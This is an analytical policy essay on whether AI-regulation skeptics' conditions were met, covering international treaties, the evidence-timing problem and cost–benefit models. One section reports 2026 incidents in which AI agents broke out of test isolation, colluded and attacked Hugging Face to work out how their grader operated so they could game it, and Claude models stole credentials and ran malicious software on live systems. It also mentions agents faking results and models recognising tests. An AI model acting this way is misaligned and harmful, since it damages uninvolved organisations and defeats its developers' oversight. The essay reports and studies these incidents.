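Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, takes the dangers of technology seriously but considers a global totalitarian state the greater threat. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said that people who worry about AI end up wanting a world government that controls every computer and logs every keystroke. Thierer makes a similar point with a prediction that the philosopher Bertrand Russell published in 1951. Russell expected human life to end within the century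 unless a single government held all the major weapons, but humanity survived without such a government.

One correct refusal shows that there are options between a world state and no rules at all, but it doesn't prove that every refusal is safe, particularly since the Cold War included several near disasters. Under New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could carry out up to eighteen inspections a year on the other's territory. Both countries kept their independence, and no third body ruled over them.

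Thiel's argument is therefore much stronger against a global regulator than against two rivals who inspect each other's data centres. He could reply that if dangerous training became possible on ordinary computers, a treaty between two governments would have to extend inspections to every country and eventually to every home. But his objection doesn't rule out a treaty as long as the hardware needed for dangerous training stays concentrated.

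### No surveillance, or no equals

Two demands recur in these arguments: a libertarian demand that no government build a surveillance state to control AI, and a nationalist demand that the skeptic's own country stay ahead. Many skeptics make both, but each demand would require a different treaty.

| Arrangement | No surveillance of private users | Own country stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A hotline for AI accidents | Satisfied | Satisfied |
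| A joint limit that auditors check at large data centres | Satisfied, if auditors can't read users' data | Not satisfied, because the leader gives up some of its lead |
| A secret national project with close monitoring at home | Not satisfied | Satisfied, if the project succeeds |
| A world body that licenses all AI | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

Better technology, such as sensors that check a limit and reveal nothing about users, could meet the libertarian demand for a treaty without global surveillance, but it can't satisfy nationalists on both sides, because two countries can't both be ahead. If someone said they opposed a joint limit because of surveillance, and still opposed it after engineers had solved that problem, they would really be defending their country's lead.

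Thierer is easier to satisfy here than Cowen or Andreessen. He wants the United States to have "the same technological capabilities as adversaries", and a joint limit that actually bound both sides would provide that equality.

He also accepts more international cooperation than his attack on treaties suggests. He praises a 2023 summit in The Hague where more than sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed general principles for military AI. He favours small groups of countries, such as the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), working together and sharing standards. He thinks export controls on chips will probably need many countries to cooperate to have a chance of working. He suggests that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could help write or enforce voluntary best practices. That agency also inspects nuclear sites under binding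 agreements, so a close copy would have more power than anything he endorses.

Above all, Thierer wants governments to keep talking. He cites the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow and says nobody yet knows what the equivalent for AI would be. The US and China may now be developing one. Reuters reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

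The dialogue doesn't require either country to admit inspectors or slow its AI development, so it satisfies both the libertarian demand and the nationalist one. For the same reason, it can't stop either country from building a dangerous system. It could help with a later limit if the two governments used it to agree on what counts as a large training run and which measurements each would accept from the other.

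## Whether the 2026 attacks by AI agents met these conditions

Before Washington announced its incident channel with Beijing in September 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies while their developers were testing them. Nobody had told the agents to attack these companies. Most of the skeptics had set out their views before the break-ins became public, so we can check whether the break-ins met the skeptics' conditions.

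### The damage and who bore it

The fullest account of the largest attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July.

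OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. The agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored their answers, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. They believed the program would check whether they had reached their answers legitimately. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

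Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. The company found no tampering with its public models. It later reported no sign of bulk theft, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this finding covers only the records the company reviewed. According to Fortune (2026), another company, Modal Labs, also reported access by OpenAI's agent.

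Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In the worst case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model's malicious software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The earliest break-ins dated from April. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them in late July, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

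The known damage was exposed data, stolen credentials and cleanup work at the organisations the agents broke into. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Many of these were not comparable to the Hugging Face attack. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

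### Six verdicts

| Condition | Verdict | What someone could fairly dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete harm | Met. Real organisations lost control of data and credentials. | The harm was small, and safer test environments might have prevented it. |
| Irreversible catastrophe | Not met. The victims can replace credentials and repair their systems. | Nobody can recall data once someone has copied it. |
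| A prediction borne out | Partly met. Agents attacked targets that their developers had not chosen. | They were still trying to pass the tests their developers had set. |
| Failure of liability | Not met. Both developers are identifiable and rich enough to pay. | A victim who notices nothing cannot sue. |
| Proof of state competence | Not tested. Companies found and contained the break-ins. | A government that required such reviews might have found them sooner. |
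| A workable treaty | Not met. The attacks show nothing about whether rivals would obey one. | They do give rivals a shared reason to exchange warnings. |

Thierer's test requires harm to be both highly probable and catastrophic. Break-ins occurred in six of Anthropic's runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A break-in is therefore unlikely in any one test, but a developer that ran a million tests under the same conditions could expect about 43. That rate depends, however, on a faulty setup that left the machines connected to the internet, and it should fall once Anthropic fixes the setup. The known harm is also far short of "catastrophic", so Thierer could accept every fact in the reports without accepting precaution.

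The attacks count more heavily against the view that governments should regulate only harmful uses, because no customer misused these models. American hacking law generally punishes people who break in intentionally, and nobody at either company appears to have intended this. Casado could still argue that such attacks don't require a new kind of policy, since developers could isolate their tests better. Anthropic's assessment supports that argument, because the company considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's case, where the agents found their own way out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

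Andreessen asked for a testable hypothesis, and one candidate was that more capable systems would more often pursue goals their operators had not set. METR found agents that recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. This fits the hypothesis, although Anthropic saw no evidence in its cases of a model pursuing its own goal.

Anthropic's three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The oldest continued after identifying the systems as live, the second concluded despite those signs that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. If newer models reliably stopped, that would count against the claim that the danger grows with capability. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish such a pattern, and the company would benefit if it were real.

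One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", and says she was surprised by what she found. People had predicted uncontrolled behaviour in general terms, but a forecast is weaker evidence if the details still surprise its supporters than if it had specified them.

Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent break-ins that victims may not discover. A company that expects victims to discover one break-in in three will, on average, face only a third of the damages. Two of Anthropic's victims learned of the attack from Anthropic itself. Courts could triple the damages to correct for undiscovered break-ins, but, as with Hanson's penalties, companies would then have more reason to hide incidents.

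An international incident channel also depends on developers detecting incidents quickly. Anthropic took about three months to find the break-ins from April, and a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. The attacks therefore support a modest international rule under which governments would share reports and require developers to check their test records promptly. They offer little support for a cap on training, because better isolation could prevent many such incidents without one.

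### Sacks's reply to the laboratories

In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and called on the industry to slow down. He said people should not dismiss the Hugging Face attack as a one-off (AFP, 2026, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*).

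David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered the next day with "go ahead." Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his post. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without anybody's permission. He said they need no antitrust exemption or government approval process, since they already face enormous product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. They also have a commercial reason to make their models reliable, he argued, because customers punish unpredictability. He added that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

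It is hard to dispute that a company can decide not to build a model it thinks is too dangerous, and that waiting for a law is a poor excuse for not doing so. His liability argument also works for the attacks that have happened so far, since either company could have paid for the damage. It does not cover Ball's case, in which the damage is several times what the firm is worth.

His advice on antitrust is less consistent. He tells the two companies that the easiest course is to agree not to build superintelligence, but in the same post he tells them to stop asking for relief from antitrust law. That law forbids many agreements between competitors to restrict output, so a duopoly that followed his advice would take a legal risk. Either company could lawfully slow down alone, but it would probably lose customers to the other.

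The lead over China also limits what a voluntary slowdown can achieve. In June, Sacks put that lead at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If the two companies halve their speed and Chinese developers keep theirs, the Chinese developers gain half a month every month and catch up in 12 to 18 months. The two companies will then be six to nine months behind where they would have been at full speed. However much they slow down, the delay they gain before losing the lead equals the lead itself.

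Amodei wants a longer delay than that. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports his view that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk. Sacks's approach could come closer to providing that much time if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down too. Otherwise, a longer delay would need the international agreement that he considers unlikely.

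In June Sacks had also said that "every month counts" in the race, which is hard to reconcile with telling both leaders to slow down. He could point out that the laboratories now claim their lead is widening. He may also have expected them to refuse, since he wrote that failing to slow down would expose their campaign as a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

OpenAI announced a pause in late September, halting training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. In *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, Wright and Shapira discussed whether this was just public relations. The pause did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long. By Thanksgiving it had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*.

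### How other skeptics responded

None of the skeptics discussed so far is known to have changed his mind because of the attacks. Buterin became more favourable to a slowdown in November, but he said his case needed no "doomer arguments". The clearest reversal came from Amodei, who had seen little sense in slowing down when others proposed it in 2023. According to Sharma, Amodei said that the models of 2023 were not capable enough to act coherently as agents or carry out significant cyberattacks, and that the situation was now "totally different". His own condition was therefore about capability, and he was saying that events had met it.

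Several opponents of regulation kept their position for reasons that match an earlier condition. In *Some of All Fears*, published on 18 September, Sharp (2026) argues from the size of the harm, calling the consequences of the Hugging Face attack "exceptionally limited". He also calls the fears of AI leaders unfalsifiable. Yet one fear he quotes has a deadline between March and September 2027. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The word "could" still makes this hard to disprove, because a swarm might have the ability and never use it.

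Narayanan, who had ruled out human extinction by 2050, did not change his view when Shapira raised the attack with him. In August, Londoño of Cato objected to a pause, and in November was still asking for light-touch rules. These positions are consistent with the demand for proportionate rules, although neither article gives a verdict on the attacks.

Sacks still opposed regulation but added a new condition. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and before OpenAI admitted its part, he defended permissionless innovation as the way America had won the internet, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, according to the headline of Kahn's response, *David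 Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026). In September Sacks told the laboratories that slowing down first would earn them "goodwill for the next conversation", but he didn't say which rule he might then accept.

Others attributed the warnings to self-interest. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, the investor Michael Burry called the proposed slowdown self-serving because competition was "coming up fast" and a delay would help the companies already ahead.

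Andreessen, Verdon, Thierer, Ball and the writers at Reason are not known to have said whether the attacks met their conditions. Cowen mentioned accumulating incidents in his August writing on markets but did not say there whether they met his. This silence proves little, because Ball had already accepted rules against catastrophic misuse, and Verdon's long interview with Hsu took place in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

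### Who gains from the warnings

Sacks had made the charge about motives long before the attacks. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. Sacks gave the same explanation before and after the attacks, so the attacks can't have been his evidence for it.

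The laboratories do have commercial reasons to want a slowdown. Each new model is expensive to train, and the subtitle of *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic has filed to go public. CzechCrunch's *Je reálné zpomalení AI?* reports that many people suspect the companies of preparing an excuse for disappointing figures. China's foreign ministry similarly accused American business leaders of seeking an advantage.

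Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better evidence than its plans to go public do. According to thezvi in *AI #191*, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. A company that warns of disaster and then asks for mild rules may want to be regulated on its own terms, or it may just be asking for what it thinks Congress will pass.

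Self-interest explains the disclosures less well. Anthropic told organisations about break-ins they hadn't noticed, which exposed it to lawsuits and embarrassment. OpenAI deserves less credit, because Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

Sacks also says that METR is not independent because it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR admits that it thought about how to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, a concern that would tend to make a report milder. A tie to Anthropic could instead make a report on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, harsher, so METR's planned review of Anthropic's own incidents will be a better test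 of Sacks's accusation.

The opponents of regulation have interests too. Johnston (2026), who writes from the safety side, used AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* He found that online attacks on AI safety advocates jumped after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September with a public warning. The most vocal accounts included those tied to a16z, the White House, and two industry-linked political groups, Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading The Future was starting with more than $100 million, including money from a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

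Johnston's data show who promoted the backlash but not that anyone coordinated it. News of a dramatic resignation would produce a burst of replies even without coordination, and he also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry. A venture capital firm's support also doesn't weaken the claim that existing liability law can replace regulation, which Johnston counted among nine "lines of attack".

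Public choice economists call coalitions like these "bootleggers and Baptists". Preachers wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their competitors. We can't tell whether the ban is a good idea from the fact that a bootlegger supports it. If Anthropic would have issued the same warning whether or not it was true, we should ignore the warning and look at the break-ins themselves, for which at least one victim, Hugging Face, had its own records.

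### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

It comes close to some of what the skeptics had said they would accept. Thierer accepts soft law, and Verdon expected auditors to appear without legislation. Cowen wanted the government to have some control and to feel in control, and a signing ceremony may provide at least that feeling. Ball's proposal required more, because the government would authorise the private inspectors.

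The accord is not the statute that Thierer and Chilson had asked for after the Fable order, and a voluntary promise does not stop a government from issuing another private order to one company. The accord also does not meet Sacks's objections. In August he had warned that voluntary standards and testing before release could become a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the industry body that polices American stockbrokers, and Sacks feared that a similar body for AI would begin as self-regulation and become compulsory.

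The accord changes very little for the conditions about international rules. The United States made no commitment to another government by signing it, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot remain outside it. Its auditors could still be useful abroad if they agreed on a common way to report break-ins during testing, because other governments could then ask their own developers to use it.

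## Whether the evidence can arrive before serious damage

Six companies can sign a voluntary accord in an afternoon, but governments usually need years to agree on a binding treaty and bring it into force. A skeptic could therefore get exactly the evidence he asked for and get it too late. Evidence can help to prevent damage only if

time to gather it + time to agree on a rule + time to put the rule into force < time until the damage.

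Lead time runs from when people accept the evidence as sufficient to when the damage occurs. The last two stages have to fit within it. If a trial convinces everybody two years before a disaster, a treaty that takes three years can't prevent that disaster, though it may prevent a later one.

Immediacy is one of the five properties Thierer generally wants a harm to have before he will accept precaution, but the more immediate a harm is, the less time there is to act on the evidence. A danger ten years away would leave enough time for a treaty but fail this requirement, and a danger close enough to meet it, perhaps six months away, would leave no time for one. The requirement suits domestic emergency powers, which a government can use within hours, much better than international rules.

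*From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a study of early warnings for tipping points, cites research showing that even an accurate warning achieves nothing unless a decision-maker can reduce the damage or intervene to stop it. An AI treaty would therefore need inspectors and monitoring equipment in place before the warning comes.

### Six doublings in two years

Suppose governments negotiate for two years while AI capability doubles every four months. Capability will have doubled six times by the time they sign an agreement, a 64-fold increase.

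A doubling time of four months is close to current estimates, most of which come from METR. METR measures a "time horizon", the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on its new set of tasks and 109 days on the older set. At those rates, the time horizon would grow by factors of about 290 and 100 over two years, compared with 11 if it doubled every seven months.

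The measurements are also getting less reliable, because the best models now succeed at most of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low standard for anyone who cares about reliability.

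In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares the benchmark with figures from inside two companies. On real research work, AI succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from the benchmark gives a task length 33 times OpenAI's. If both grew 64-fold, OpenAI's would reach 17 hours and the extrapolated one 14 weeks of full-time work. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If he is right, negotiators have more time than the benchmark suggests.

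Other evidence suggests they have less time. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If AI did shorten the doubling time from four months to two, a two-year negotiation would span 12 doublings, an increase by a factor of 4,096.

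None of these factors measures danger. METR mostly uses self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can score. Writing harmless accounting software might take a system weeks, while finding a flaw in a hospital's network might take an hour. Danger also depends on who can use the system, what else an attack requires and how good the defences are. It may not rise smoothly. If an attack has ten difficult steps and AI can help with nine, a novice who can't do the tenth can't carry out the attack, but a small improvement in the AI could make it possible.

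Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether serious risks will occur. He may be right about the size of the risk, but the doublings still show how quickly evidence about AI goes out of date. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to update their international review of AI safety early because a yearly edition could not keep up.

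### How long two treaties took

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and took effect on 1 January 1989.

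*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who point out that scientists predicted the damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it. Researchers could test the chemistry in a laboratory and measure ozone from the ground. The damage also built up over decades, so most of the harm to health still lay ahead when the Montreal Protocol took effect. But the evidence came too late to prevent the ozone hole, which still opens every southern spring.

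Governments acted against CFCs before the proof was complete. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole when countries signed the Montreal Protocol. The first version of the protocol required only a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs. In 1990, with better evidence, governments agreed to phase them out.

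The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the arms treaty closest to this pattern. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a test ban in 1958 but could not agree on inspections. In October 1962, the Cuban Missile Crisis nearly led to nuclear war. The three countries signed the treaty in August 1963, and it entered into force that October. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the three countries could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests, which they could not reliably detect without inspectors.

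The evidence came early enough here because scientists could measure fallout in milk and children's teeth long before anyone could count the resulting deaths. The missile crisis frightened two leaders into finishing a negotiation that their diplomats had spent four years on, but it added nothing to the evidence about fallout.

| | Montreal Protocol | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | June 1974 | March 1954 |
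| Event that hastened agreement | May 1985 | October 1962 |
| Signature | September 1987 | August 1963 |
| Entry into force | January 1989 | October 1963 |
| From first warning to force | 14.5 years | 9.6 years |
| From hastening event to force | 3.6 years | 1 year |
| Four-month doublings after that event | 11 | 3 |

An AI treaty could take longer than a year after a frightening incident. Both negotiations finished quickly because people had prepared for years. For ozone, governments had signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before the British discovery appeared in print. It required no cuts but committed them to share research and keep meeting. For AI, Washington and Beijing announced their dialogue only in September 2026.

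More evidence might not have produced earlier limits on nuclear arms. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what the weapons could do. But the historian Ferguson explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that the Soviets weren't ready to discuss limits on their strategic forces until they had caught up with the United States. Like Alexander, he thinks China has a reason to make a deal on AI while it is behind, and he adds that China is vulnerable to American pre-emption. If rivals delay because of their relative strength, convincing skeptics of the danger won't shorten the delay.

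### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

A simple model shows when waiting for evidence is worthwhile. Let C be the cost of a rule, D the damage it would prevent, p the chance that the danger is real, and q the chance that, if it is, a warning comes in time to act. Then

cost of acting now = C

expected cost of waiting = p[qC + (1 − q)D].

Waiting costs nothing if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If the danger is real and a timely warning comes, governments pay for the rule then. If no timely warning comes, they suffer the damage. Waiting is therefore better when

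q > (pD − C) ÷ [p(D − C)].

| Chance of danger (p) | Cost of the rule (C) | Damage (D) | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 200 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 200 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 200 | 0.50 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate a real pattern. A very cheap rule, such as an incident hotline, is worth adopting unless a timely warning is almost certain. A rule that costs 10, which equals the expected damage (0.05 × 200), is never worth adopting in advance.

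Accelerationists and their critics disagree largely about C, the harm done by the cap. Suppose a cap on AI training causes 1 unit of lost growth. Someone might also think it raises the chance of a lasting tyranny by 2 percentage points, and that such a tyranny would be as bad as the disaster itself, a loss of 200 units. They should then add 0.02 × 200 = 4, which makes C 5, and waiting is justified if a timely warning is only 51 percent likely. If they think the cap raises the chance of tyranny by 4.5 points, C is 10 and they should wait even if no warning will ever come. Verdon could therefore accept every estimate of the danger from AI and still reject the cap. But he would have to defend the 4.5 points, and he has no more data for them than the people he calls doomers have for p.

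The rule may also fail. If it works with probability s, we replace D with sD in the condition for waiting. When s is 0.5 and C is 1, the required q falls from 0.90 to 0.81. When C is 5, it falls from 0.51 to zero, so a rule that was a close call becomes a bad idea. Thierer's doubts about whether rivals would comply therefore matter most for expensive rules.

In the formula, a rule costs the same later as it does now. Evidence might lower the later cost by showing which systems to leave alone, but governments acting in an emergency might choose a much harsher rule. If a rule that costs 1 today would cost 20 in an emergency, the required q rises to 1, so waiting can at best do as well as acting now.

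The time past treaties took gives a rough idea of q. Suppose the evidence convinces people before any damage occurs, and the damage is equally likely to come at any time in the ten years after that. A treaty as fast as the test ban would arrive in time in 90 percent of cases, and one that took as long as the Montreal Protocol did after the discovery of the ozone hole would in 64 percent. Even the faster treaty falls just short of the 90.5 percent required if C is 1, but both are fast enough if C is 5. If the damage is instead equally likely to come at any time within three years, the faster treaty arrives in time in only 67 percent of cases and the slower one never does.

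A skeptic who prefers to wait therefore has a reason to help shorten the negotiations. Every month that diplomats and engineers save by preparing early raises q and makes waiting safer.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the report. Both sides can cite it because it recommends no particular policy.

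*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the previous edition's version, in which early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary" and delay could "even make mitigation impossible". The 2026 edition adds that early policies might be harmful, which brings it slightly closer to the skeptics' view. On loss of control, though, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had found that if AI progress is extremely rapid and systems commonly hide their real aims, waiting until the risk is clear may leave too little time for the technical work.

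Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests more often, and that developers keep much of what they know private.

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much evidence before making any rules makes the evidence harder to get. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because opponents can use the documents in court. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if every flight carried a 28 percent risk of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

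Their remedy distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. For example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They grant that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list fifteen goals for process rules, including registration of the most advanced systems, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and prompt incident reports.

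They quote Casado among those who ask for evidence first, but they disagree with him less than their tone suggests. Several of these duties would help researchers measure marginal risk, so he has a reason to support at least some of them.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare such demands to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. By 1965, researchers had large studies of smokers who had died, so the industry was disputing evidence that already existed, whereas Casado is asking about disasters that haven't happened. The comparison does show how a permanent demand for more research can help an industry. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had business affiliations that the article didn't disclose.

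Libertarians can object that process rules lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. Anyone who accepts public choice economics will find this reply too trusting, since officials may want more power whatever the information shows. An expiry date or a narrow list of permitted uses would answer the objection better.

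The 1985 ozone framework mainly committed its members to study the problem and exchange data, before they agreed to cut anything. Governments could begin the same way with AI, by sharing incident reports and test methods.

### The best case for waiting

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for restraint while accepting that AI creates real risks of misuse. They require stronger justification for government actions that are precautionary, that restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or that bypass normal lawmaking.

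Accelerationists and libertarian skeptics doubt that restricting access can gain more than a few months, because rivals and open models soon catch up. To gain more time, a government would have to control which models anyone may publish, and extend those controls as training became cheaper. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

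The restrictions in this example would be even more worrying in a treaty. A government can repeal its own mistaken law, but it might need the consent of many others to amend a treaty. Bengio and colleagues also note that international coordination leaves countries less free to experiment with different rules. They add that some existing rules depend on how much computing power developers use to train a model, although developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions. If negotiators had put a threshold based on training alone in a treaty, they would already have to revise it.

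Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Hospitals and power grids could use AI to find their own security flaws, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures help whether or not an attacker used AI. In the model, they reduce the damage, D. Halving D to 100 would lower the required q from 0.90 to 0.81 for a rule that costs 1, and from 0.51 to zero for one that costs 5.

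But resilience also has to be in place before serious damage occurs, and they call the US government's record on it underwhelming. They warn that policymakers who don't invest in it may be forced into restrictions that are more onerous and less effective, like the emergency rule that costs 20. Their essay is about misuse, so it offers less against a system that escapes its developer's control. They support delaying only the harshest measures, and only while governments work hard on others. They also favour transparency and auditing requirements, which overlap with what Casper and colleagues want.

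### Agreeing now on a rule that binds later

Governments could negotiate a rule today that binds nobody until AI crosses a stated threshold. This would remove most of the negotiation from the lead time. Developers already make promises of this kind, called if-then commitments. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and these differ in how they define the thresholds and what the companies will do on reaching them.

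A treaty would have to settle both points. For example, several countries' testing institutes could run the same large laboratory trial with novices. If two institutes found that a model at least doubled the share of novices who finished, members would bar their developers for one year from publishing the weights of any model at least as capable. The ban would then lapse unless the institutes confirmed the result. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that developers should disclose both the trigger and how they will turn a signal into an action. Otherwise, a government could agree that a model had crossed the threshold but dispute what should happen next.

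We can put this option into the model. Suppose the rule costs 5 once it binds, preparation costs 0.1, and the trigger has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm if the danger isn't real. Suppose also that it gives a timely warning in 80 percent of the cases where the danger is real. The expected cost is

0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.05 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 200) ≈ 2.8.

Acting now would mean a loss of 5, and waiting without an agreement would mean a loss of 5.1 if the chance of a timely warning were 50 percent. The triggered rule does better than acting now if the chance of a timely warning is above 57 percent, so its value depends mostly on how good the tests are.

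An agreed threshold might also make cooperation easier. *From trends to optimized forecasts* cites evidence that countries are likely to cooperate less when they are uncertain where a dangerous threshold lies. Each country can see that its own share matters when all of them know how much restraint will avert a disaster, but without that knowledge it can hope that the others have already done enough. A treaty can't reveal where the real danger begins, but it can at least give governments a common threshold to monitor.

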